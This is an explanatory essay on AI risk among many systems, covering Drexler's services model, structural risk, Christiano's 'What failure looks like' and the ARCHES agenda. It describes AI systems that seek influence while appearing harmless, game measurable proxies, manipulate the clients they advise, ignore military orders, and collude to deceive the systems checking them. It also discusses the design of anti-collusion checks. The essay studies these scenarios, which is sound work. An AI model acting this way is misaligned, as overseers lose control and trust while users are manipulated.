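# Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and the risks that arise among many AI systems

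## Drexler's model of AI services and the risks he accepts

Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerned a single machine. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed this idea into a detailed scenario in which one AI system improves itself until it has far more power than the rest of the world, then arranges the world to suit its own goals. A future with one dominant power, whether a machine, a firm or a state, is called unipolar, and one with several AI-enabled powers is called multipolar.

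Between January 2019 and the middle of 2020, four works shifted the focus away from a single machine. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that superintelligent-level AI could take the form of many services. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) wrote about risks from the incentives among firms and states. "What failure looks like", an essay by Paul Christiano (2019), described a gradual loss of human control. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) set out a research agenda for a world with many AI systems and many people in charge of them, and Critch developed its argument further in 2021. Drexler's report is the most hopeful of the four, and the other three are easiest to judge by comparison with it.

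### How general ability could come from services

In a 2018 talk with the same title as his report, Drexler said that people first imagined advanced AI by extrapolating from human thinking, because actual AI was still rudimentary. He proposed starting instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform. He uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Later discussion relies on a tighter definition from Sotala (2020), in which a service delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources, in bounded time.

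An agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about goals in the world, can be a service under that definition. Sotala counts agents trained by trial and error in separate episodes as services, and Drexler treats task-focused agents as one class of product among others. Drexler's criticism is aimed at a narrower category he calls the "AGI agent" (for artificial general intelligence), a single opaque system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

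The case for Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, starts from the assumption that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that still need people, so advances in AI would speed up all of AI research, including the research that produces the next advances. Drexler pointed to early examples from 2017, in which programs searched for better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected that to last for some time. But this feedback gets faster as more tasks are automated, and no system has to rewrite itself for the technology to improve, just as computers help improve chip design without redesigning themselves.

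The deduction is hard to resist because anyone who fears the single machine already grants the premise. It shows that very rapid progress is possible without an AGI agent. Whether people will choose that route is a separate question, which Drexler answers by looking at their incentives. In the classic scenario, the machine becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at seizing power. At that point, its developers have a tool that could build almost any AI product they want. They have little reason to put the tool inside an autonomous agent, which would be harder to build and no more useful.

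Drexler also separates the development of a system from the deployed product. A system can be competent without continuing to learn. An expert who took a drug that blocked new memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that person intelligent. People tend to conflate learning with competence because the two are entangled in humans. Software developers routinely separate them when they train, fix, test and then release a system. A translation program does not need to include the software that built it. Deployed systems can also pool their experience. With a fleet of *N* self-driving cars, a central developer can gather a given amount of driving in 1/*N* of the time, spread the cost of training over all the cars, and test the upgrade before any car receives it.

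Combining services then gives breadth. A self-driving car with a conversational interface contains components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting meaning, each of which can be used elsewhere. Drexler extends this pattern to services that find and coordinate other services, and to services that develop new ones. Services of this last kind interpret a request, ask for clarification, propose a design, build it, test it and monitor it in use. A range of services that includes developing new services can, in the limit, take on any task. Drexler regards this as general intelligence, which belongs to the range as a whole rather than to any single service. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he makes the point by playing on the abbreviations, with the C ("comprehensive") in CAIS matching the G ("general") in AGI.

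Drexler argues that a system with superhuman knowledge can still stay within its task, and he uses translation as an example. A translation system takes in one text and returns another, and then the task is over. Knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering helps it translate, and there is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping. But if developers optimize the system for both quality and economy of computation, any effort it spends on something other than the translation counts against it. Drexler writes that the components that develop AI would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination" for the same reason.

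The example reflects a disagreement with Bostrom about goals. Bostrom had argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler uses the second claim to limit the first. He argues that if an intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have a bounded one, such as translating a single page, which gives it no reason to preserve itself after the page is done.

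He applies similar reasoning to collections of systems. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Drexler observes that an agent that acts only once satisfies this trivially, and that no standard method exists for adding the utility functions of several agents into one. A pool of services that compete for work and criticize each other's proposals therefore need not behave as one large agent. (He has a further argument that such services can be kept from colluding.)

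Translation is a favorable example for Drexler's model because it has a natural end and a reader can look at the output before acting on it. Managing an investment fund has less of both properties, and Drexler singles out agents that people build to maximize money as a particularly difficult problem. Pursuing resources and self-preservation would make a service worse at its job, but he expects those goals to be "hotly pursued by human organizations" that use the services.

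### What he describes and what he recommends

Drexler uses CAIS both to describe how AI develops and to advise developers. He argues that AI already advances through the automation of research tasks and reaches the world as services, and that this can continue without a break up to a superintelligent level. He advises developers to keep to this pattern because testing components separately and having some systems critique what others propose makes it easier to avoid the dangers of self-modifying agents. He considers it fortunate that his advice matches how AI already develops, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not slow them down.

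Drexler does not believe that AI will develop as services regardless of what people do; if it would, his advice would be unnecessary. He thinks that somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. His description is best read as a claim that very powerful services come first, or readily could, and that the dangerous agents arrive in a world that already has them. The model also leaves open who owns the services. Drexler finds automated research compatible with both wide distribution and strong centralization, so CAIS does not by itself make the future multipolar.

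Drexler makes a larger concession when he writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A company can give a scheduling service a longer memory, then a budget, then authority to hire other services, and people may not notice at any step that it has become a different kind of system. Calling a product a service is no evidence that it is safe. Safety has to come from limits on the task, time, information and resources, and someone has to maintain those limits.

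### The risks in the list

Drexler devotes a section of the report to risks, titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The first risk is that services could build the agents he hopes to make unnecessary. A comprehensive range of services includes making agents, and nothing in the technology restricts these to bounded ones. He writes that such agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks if their makers do not properly direct or constrain them. He again replies that the order of arrival matters, because a world that has already prepared itself with superintelligent-level security services need not fall to an agent that appears later. That preparation depends on governments and companies acting before they have to.

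The next three risks can arise even if no AI system has goals of its own. Advanced services could empower people who intend harm, in ways that Drexler does not try to list. He hopes that the same services will help to detect them, and he calls for the study of new policies. Services could also disrupt employment, privacy, business models and military security even when nobody intends harm, because "one person's service may be another person's threat". He treats this as a political and legal problem, since the disrupted and the disruptors may both have legitimate interests. Finally, some services could be seductive or addictive, and the people they harm may welcome them.

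The last risk is that services that work well individually might, when coupled, begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler takes this possibility seriously because evolution produced powerful agents from ancestors with much simpler minds. He expects unwanted interactions among services to be routine, so researchers would see many small failures and learn which arrangements to avoid. That would be gentler than a sudden confrontation with one overwhelming machine, but it assumes that the early failures are visible and that developers are able to act on them. He offers no test for when a set of coupled services has become an agent, and asks for research on the conditions under which this could happen.

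Drexler concludes in the preface that problems about what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and that the services model moves attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". His list of risks reflects this focus. It covers what people might do with services out of malice and what might happen to people through disruption or temptation, but it includes little about the pressures that people and institutions put on one another. Drexler does discuss competition elsewhere in the report, most directly where he argues that leaders will keep strategic decisions in human hands.

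### What Drexler has held since 2023

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words, arrived soon after the report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He said the services model adds to concerns about agents rather than replacing them. He assumed those concerns were important, and thought that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably.

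Drexler also corrected his expectation that specialized services would come from specialized systems, since one general technology could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He judged that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single broad agent would be needlessly complex. It also suggested that general agents were closer than he had thought. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate dangerous ones. He kept the core of his position, which was that people adapt general models to focused roles and that the dominant threat would come from human irresponsibility, pursuit of power or malice.

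Drexler, now at the research institute RAND Europe, has continued the argument in a series of essays, *AI Prospects*. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that guaranteeing the good behaviour of a superintelligent entity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He thinks it is unnecessary because institutions can organize AI without creating such an entity. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose among them with AI advice, specialized agents would carry out the pieces within a budget and a schedule, and other systems would monitor the results and report to people. He thinks it is insufficient because incompetent, irresponsible or malicious people could still build something harmful. He adds that many AI risks have no technical solution. The essay keeps the 2019 model but describes its institutional structure in more detail and names human choice as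 a component.

*The Resource Frame* (2026) gives Drexler's current view of why AI systems need not behave like living creatures. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. Developers select parameters and designs for performance on tasks, and do not aim to make a particular system persist. Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, including survival. They learn such patterns from human writing, and some training methods and designs could strengthen them. He thinks this kind of agency depends on what developers do, so they can change it. He considers the risks serious but "differently located". He worries most about systems that succeed in pleasing people and, in doing so, wear down their judgement and independence, and on this he refers readers to Christiano's essay.

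He also argues that to refute the claim that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, he needs only one workable design that stays bounded. That is logically right, but the existence of such a design wouldn't show that firms and armies will choose it when their rivals are also choosing, and it would protect few people if few used it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis from the same winter, Drexler's main answer to this problem is the hope that vast new resources and defensive technology will make cooperation more attractive, though he says explicitly that the pressures towards cooperation do not work automatically.

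Drexler believes that events have proved him right. In the same synthesis he reads the "agentic" products of recent years as organized, task-focused work, and in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) he describes models that direct teams of specialized agents, so that even the generalist has a specialized role. Today's systems match the 2019 picture only partly. Companies sell general models as services, leave them mostly unchanged between releases, and use them to automate AI research without any one system rewriting itself. But a few very broad models do the work that Drexler had assigned to many narrower ones, and the product is no longer cleanly separate from the means of development, since the model that a customer rents to write software can also write the software for training its successor. The limits on a system also come from a different place. In the translation example they came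 from the task itself, whereas a general model running as an agent or a team of agents gets many of its limits from the customer's instructions, permissions and budget. The same model can therefore be a bounded service in one use and much closer to an open-ended agent in another, depending on what its user wants and what the user's competitors are doing.

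## Risks that come from incentives and relations among actors

A customer may give an AI service more authority because competitors have done the same. This can be dangerous even if the customer means no harm and the service works as its developers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a "structural perspective" to cover such dangers in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Their article appeared a month after Drexler's report, and both had ties to the same Oxford institute.

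### What accidents and misuse leave out

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident means that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as ethics guidelines, better engineering and punishment for culprits. They argued that the chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

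Structural risk, in their sense, comes from how a technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation shapes the technology. They distinguish it from misuse and accidents by asking what would have to change to make the harm less likely. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access, and for an accident, it is an engineer's competence or caution. A structural analysis assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, just as it may be more useful after an avalanche to ask why the slope had become so steep than to ask what set it off.

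Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways contributed to the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how such a mechanism could work but not that it is common.

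AI could similarly change the structure of a situation. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack (a second-strike capability). By improving the collection and processing of data, AI might let one state track another's missiles and submarines, which had been safe because they were hard to find. A government that feared losing its forces would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is. In their parallel example from computer security, AI that helped attackers more than defenders would push states to break into each other's networks early. Their economic examples were monopoly, the replacement of workers by capital and the erosion of privacy.

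Their example of structure influencing AI, rather than the reverse, is better documented. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

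Within a country, regulators and courts can relieve such pressure by imposing the same rules on every competitor, but no comparable authority exists among states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage. Two governments can sincerely hold that position and still acquire the weapons if each suspects the other of building them first.

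### A false alarm between two armed states

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) uses a short scenario called the "flash war" to examine the boundary between an accident and a structural failure. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically and with full force. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In the other version, teams of people watch each system's output under public orders to retaliate if they perceive an attack. One team receives false information from its system, and the resulting war also kills everyone.

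This is an accident, since a detector failed, and engineers could make it less likely by building more reliable detectors. But the failure is fatal only because each country responds to the threat of annihilation by threatening the same. Critch describes this background as a high level of distrust with no means of de-escalation, and connects it to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk. He concludes that the same event can be both an accident and a result of structural risk, and that each description suggests a different way to prevent it.

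If false alarms happen *f* times a year and each one leads to war with probability *r*, the expected number of wars per year is *f* × *r*. Better sensors lower *f*, while a hotline between the capitals or a rule that delays retaliation lowers *r*. With one false alarm every ten years and an even chance that it leads to war, the expected rate is one war every twenty years. Halving either *f* or *r* halves that rate.

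In practice the two numbers affect each other. A government that trusts its detectors more may give its officers less time to question them, so lowering *f* can make *r* worse. An arms race can also push a government to deploy a detector before testing it properly, which raises *f*. Repairing the faulty detector would have prevented this war, so the scenario does not fully meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that changing one agent makes little difference. Even after the repair, though, a single new fault in either country could lead to the same outcome.

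The version with people in it bears on Drexler's expectation that leaders will keep strategic decisions in human hands. The officers formally make the decision, but their orders and the false report leave them little to decide. Critch may underrate what a person can add here. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. Human control can lower *r*, but how far depends on how much time the officers have and how free they are to doubt the machine. Critch grants that a slower war gives peacemakers more chances to step in, but adds that two sides could also destroy each other slowly, by reluctantly building more and more lethal robots.

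### Whether the category is useful

If one event can be both an accident and a structural failure, the boundaries of the structural category are unclear. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) that structure is mainly a perspective that can be applied to any risk. On their view, instead of asking what share of AI risk is structural, which makes no sense, we can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how far changing them would reduce it. They still found it useful to group AI risks that have structural causes, such as the Uber crash. They treated separately the harms that AI makes more likely without being their immediate cause, such as a nuclear war between states that no longer trust their second-strike forces.

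Clarke later became more doubtful. When a commenter objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, Clarke replied that sorting risks this way mostly adds a confusing layer of abstraction. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of these. This is a good reason not to sort risks into three categories or estimate the size of each. It is a weaker objection to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main point, because a checklist that includes incentives already contains what they wanted to add.

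Krueger (2023) made the opposite complaint in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. He believes that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk", here mainly the risk of human extinction) from AI is structural, as with climate change. He expects people to knowingly accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. In his view, neither term describes this, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and "misuse" suggests that a villain wanted it.

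Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that people can call harm from a company's product an "accident" and still blame the company, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. To Shah, "structural" was the word that sounded as though no person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

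Both are partly right, because they are discussing blame and prevention together. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post describes a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A court could place Uber's engineers somewhere on that scale without deciding whether a more careful team would have resisted the same pressure, because people can be at fault for a harm even if replacing them would not have prevented it.

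In the same exchange, Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, defended the distinction between catastrophes that the people who switched on an AI system wanted and those they did not. Krueger replied that even a very broad definition of "accident", as something not intended by whoever ran "the AGI code", assumes that there is a single program to run. Under Comprehensive AI Services there would be no such program. Thousands of firms and offices would run their own services, and for some outcomes no single group's intentions could determine whether the result was an accident.

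### Many people delegating to many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020) set out a research agenda for this situation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They describe every use of AI as delegation from people to systems, and classify it first by whether one or many parties delegate, then by whether they delegate to one or many systems. In single/single delegation, one person or one well-organized institution relies on one system. In single/multi delegation, one party relies on several systems, as when a company runs a fleet of them. In multi/single delegation, several parties share control of one system, and in multi/multi delegation, many parties rely on many systems. They observe that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had focused on single/single delegation.

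"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" argues that single/single delegation, in which one person or institution delegates to one AI system, is unlikely to last if the system is powerful. Outsiders will want a share of control over the system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have a financial incentive to sell copies, and rival groups have an incentive to reproduce its capabilities. Learning to make one system serve one user could therefore lead to multi/multi delegation, in which many people or institutions delegate to many systems, before anyone understands how to manage it.

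People might cope with that through ordinary politics. Critch and Krueger point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to stop producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They offer the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a reason for pessimism. It came from the interaction of competing investors' trading algorithms. They do not predict which precedent will apply, but conclude that researchers should study multi/multi delegation before the world depends on it.

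The agenda also introduces the term "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through agriculture and industry, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. Such a change would probably be fatal to humans unless someone took great care to prevent that, because people need particular ranges of temperature, air pressure and oxygen, while machines already work under the sea and in space.

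An AI system can be prepotent without being an agent or superintelligent. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. Such a collection could be prepotent because it surpasses the best human teams at science and engineering, is skilled at manipulating nations, or can copy itself faster than people could respond. Similarly, a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal if it gets past the immune system. Because the definition depends on a system's effects, developers could find out too late that it applied. Critch and Krueger accept this drawback and call for a theory that would let developers recognize prepotence in advance.

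Because a collection of AI systems counts as a system, prepotent AI could appear without anyone building it. In one example, a group deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning development. The system lacks some key ability until another group publishes an algorithm, which the system finds and uses to gain that ability. Neither group is solely responsible, just as no single country is responsible for the combined effect of carbon emissions.

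Critch and Krueger list four social conditions that would make such outcomes more likely, including a development race in which each team spends less on safety to win. Another is human enfeeblement, as people lose skills they no longer practise. A third is poor public discussion of the danger because of false alarms, party politics, secrecy or the subject's association with science fiction.

The remaining condition is economic displacement. If autonomous companies replaced human institutions in mining, manufacturing and finance, and traded mainly with each other, people would lose the bargaining power they have from being needed. An economy that could sustain itself and grow without people might be prepotent as a whole even if no single company in it was. Critch later developed this into a detailed scenario. The Future of Life Institute reported, in notes to a podcast about the agenda, that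 he sees the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk.

The agenda's reference list does not include Drexler's report, although the report had been public for well over a year. But the two works start from a similar idea, that the important properties of AI can belong to a collection of systems. Drexler uses this idea to argue that general intelligence does not require a dangerous agent, while Critch and Krueger argue from it that danger can arise without an agent. These claims are compatible, as the example of the published algorithm shows. The system in that example becomes prepotent when components from different developers are combined, which is the normal way to create new abilities in Drexler's model.

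### Whether safe services would remove structural risk

Drexler comes closest to this subject when he argues that a well-prepared world need not fall to a hostile AI agent. He names the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself gives its neighbours a reason to arm. He says it arises because supposedly defensive systems can also attack, and he proposes using advanced AI to build security services that can only defend. AI systems would first play attackers and defenders in simulated conflicts. The simulated physics would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have far more resources. Governments would deploy the defences that held up, with a wide margin, before any threat appeared. Surveillance would then establish the most that an untrustworthy actor could physically do, and enforcement would block the rest.

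Drexler reaches this picture by setting aside "thorny, path-dependent questions of human perceptions, preferences, objectives, opportunities, and actions". He admits that the transition would depend on whether powerful, cautious actors came to see their interests as compatible, and he does not claim to have solved that problem. But the questions he sets aside are the subject of structural analysis, and they affect his proposal. Surveillance good enough to limit what every actor can do would presumably also find missiles and submarines, which is how AI undermines deterrence in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example. An impartial operator might remove that threat, but somebody has to build the system first, and the builder's rivals have to believe that the operator is impartial.

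Drexler makes a similar argument against a different plan, in which a single AI agent with good values takes control of the world. He says this would be difficult to do without provoking powerful actors to oppose it pre-emptively. A worldwide security service could provoke them too. Some defensive technology avoids this problem. For example, he mentions operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees, which a state can install without weakening its neighbour's ability to retaliate. His proposal is stronger for defences of this kind than for surveillance and enforcement.

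His model also leaves open whether capability centralizes, which could happen if proprietary tools sped up a leader so much that the others fell far behind. He sees policy advantages in both outcomes, since centralization makes control easier and division lets organizations depend on and inspect one another. But rivals who expect the leader to pull away for good have a reason to skimp on testing now, and any agreement needs more parties if capability stays widely spread. A single dominant power might end the rivalry, but the others would have time to resist while it emerged.

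Suppose, then, that every service does its task, stays within its limits and obeys its client. Structural risk would still follow from four premises:

- Clients have conflicting interests, as Drexler grants in his list of risks.
- Limits on a service's task, time and resources do not limit its effect on outsiders. A program that takes in sonar data and returns the positions of submarines is as bounded as a translation program, and the better it works, the more it alarms the country that owns the submarines.
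- Outsiders can respond in ways that increase the danger to everyone, for instance by putting missiles on higher alert.
- The parties cannot reliably promise restraint and check that others are keeping their promises. If they could, both sides would often do better by agreeing not to build the tracking program or raise the alert.

The premises about conflicting interests and effects on outsiders are hard to deny. The history of arms races supports the premise about dangerous responses, although nobody knows how often AI would provoke them. Drexler's best reply is that advanced services could make it easier to make promises and to check them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that effective international norms need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring and the political means to punish violations. AI services could plausibly improve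 monitoring and help negotiators find terms. But punishment depends on governments being willing to act, and making a service safer for its user does not make them more willing. Rival states have sometimes established such norms anyway, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A world of safe services would therefore begin with much the same structural risks but better tools for reducing them, which governments would have to agree to use.

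## Measurable goals, influence-seeking and whether AI systems can check one another

Structural risk can arise even when every AI service does what its client wants. Christiano's 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, instead describes what could happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. It covers the two problems he considers most important in that case. In Part I, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people slowly lose their influence over the future. In Part II, some systems seek power for themselves, and people may lose control suddenly.

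### When measures replace purposes

Part I begins by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether she would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error will not help him decide, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. The method therefore favours goals that people can measure over short periods. Christiano's next premise is that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are not, since it can search through far more strategies than people can. Institutions already lean towards measurable goals, and he expects the two tendencies to reinforce each other.

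Because people cannot directly measure what they care about, they will give AI systems a measurable proxy. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. A company can raise its profits by serving customers or by manipulating them and capturing its regulators. Christiano expects the harmful methods to prevail eventually, as optimization gets stronger. Investors who try to use their profits to change the world would end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded.

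For a while, people would notice these problems and repair the proxies. But as the system grew more complex, the repairs would become too difficult for human reasoning and require trial and error, so they too would be aimed at something measurable. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

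Christiano's argument depends most on his claim that AI would weaken people's ability to see and correct the gap between a proxy and its purpose. Such gaps have always existed, as when schools teach to the test, and societies have coped because parents, journalists and courts could still see them. They would be harder to see if, for example, governments optimized laws to look as though they solve problems. Christiano admits that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that thoughtful people would disagree about whether things were getting worse.

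### Services that please the people they harm

Drexler reaches a similar worry by thinking about markets. He observes that companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages that appeal to people, whether or not they are true. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. He adds that even a system that gives people what they think they want can have bad results, like foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health.

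Drexler is most precise about advice. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a plan that would be worth *v* if the client carried it out, and the client accepts it with probability *p*. If developers optimize the adviser for results, it maximizes *p* × *v*, so it can raise its score by making acceptance more likely. In an invented example, a plan worth 100 that clients accept 40% of the time scores 40, and a description that hides the plan's risks and doubles acceptance raises the score to 80. He proposes optimizing for results *on condition that* the client accepts. The score is then *v*, which is 100 under either description, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

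Developers can adopt this rule, but Drexler points out that doing so may put them at a competitive disadvantage. If success is measured by market demand, the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one. This is the problem Christiano describes in Part I, with popularity as the proxy. Drexler's rule also runs into Christiano's measurement problem because it requires an estimate of *v*, which is hard to make when a plan's value becomes clear only after many years.

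Drexler and Christiano largely agree on this subject but differ more about remedies. Drexler thinks that effective countermeasures against AI-enabled deception will probably need persuasive AI too. Christiano would expect that AI to become one more system pursuing a measurable target, such as the number of people who report trusting it.

### How training could select for influence-seeking

Part II concerns policies, the rules by which trained systems choose what to do. Training tries a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. *What failure looks like* assumes that training will eventually produce policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. Some of these might be influence-seeking, which means they tend to preserve or increase their own power whatever their task. Such a policy would also score well, because performing well in training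 is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore cannot use the score alone to distinguish it from a policy that only tries to do the task.

Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. Many different goals give a system some reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He doubted that this would prevent the problem, because if the system still understood its goal imperfectly when it became sophisticated, seeking a little more influence could raise its score as much as understanding the goal better would. He found it very plausible that ordinary training would produce influence-seeking, and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every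 time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Researchers have begun to study this selection quantitatively. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Such measurements could replace some of the general arguments on both sides with evidence about particular traits.

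Testing may not remove influence-seeking systems once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. Early on, these systems would make themselves useful by selling services or giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. Drexler hopes that many small failures will teach researchers which arrangements to avoid, but Christiano worries that people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a warning from a medium-sized one, and may put off expensive precautions until it is too late.

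The catastrophe in Part II would probably begin with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and make the shock worse, pushing other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, where they would fail too. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate with human institutions and more reason to secure a strong position in the aftermath. This could look like an ordinary disaster at first, but it would leave people facing powerful systems that they could not get rid of.

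In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording leads readers to think no robot armies seize control in these scenarios. He argued that if the armies that matter are automated by then, people in a conflict with AI systems would face military force they cannot overcome. Christiano agreed that this was an important aspect of Part II. The essay does include a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order, their automated forces ignore it, and the leaders' attempts to respond fail in the same way.

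### What bounded tasks can prevent

Drexler's first reply is the point he made against Bostrom, that a bounded task gives a system no use for long-term power. Drexler extends it to practical tasks in general, which he thinks are, or can be, limited in scope and duration. He includes tasks such as asking users what they want, monitoring quality and upgrading other services. (He does see a drift towards self-preservation and the acquisition of resources in the economy as a whole, which he distinguishes from a will.)

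Drexler adds that stronger optimization can make a system safer, because designing well for one purpose excludes others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Developers can penalize an AI system for using computation as well as for unintended effects on people, so a harmful plan that needs a great deal of computation may never get started.

The reply is strong against a system that spends effort on schemes unrelated to its work, but Part II describes a system whose power-seeking helps it do its work well. Developers who measure only performance and cost would have no reason to remove the power-seeking unless a system without it performed as well for less money. Because general models have spread, pressure to cut costs also removes fewer off-task abilities than Drexler predicted. His point about goals holds up better, since a model can be able to do many things without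 seeking power.

He acknowledges that the limits are sometimes missing. For example, a company might train a system with full internet access to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. It would be following its instructions, and the danger would come from an objective with no natural end. Christiano accepts that developers may reduce influence-seeking by not training a whole system from start to finish on a single measure, because people would then understand its reasoning better. Drexler's preference for separate, testable components therefore helps on both accounts.

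### Whether AI systems can check one another

Drexler does not want safety to depend on every component having the right goals. He argues that a group of AI systems can be trustworthy even when none of its members is, provided they do not collude. Collusion here means cooperation among AI systems to deceive the people who rely on them to check one another. He considers systems that answer questions, and assumes that developers can control what information each one receives. His conditions for and against collusion come with practical ways to arrange the better ones:

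| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design that disrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can spoil it | Varied critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Proposers and critics work against each other |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden | Fixed copies keep no memory between problems |
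| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Little shared knowledge of them | Each system gets only the information it needs |

Drexler argues that developers would want most of these designs anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers. He thinks even extremely capable systems would infer that systems unlike themselves exist and that joining a deception is risky. He quotes an earlier remark by Christiano that the case for robust collusion relies on many unstated assumptions, so the two are closer on this point than Part II might suggest.

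In *What failure looks like*, however, Christiano gives two reasons why the checks might fail. He compares them to an immune system, and argues that they work only while the systems doing the checking understand influence-seekers better than they are understood in return. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems must do the checking, and training may select for influence-seeking in those systems too. He also argues that a messy, distributed economy gives influence-seekers more ways to expand their power. The diversity of services Drexler describes can make a conspiracy harder, but having many services also gives an influence-seeker more potential customers, allies and targets.

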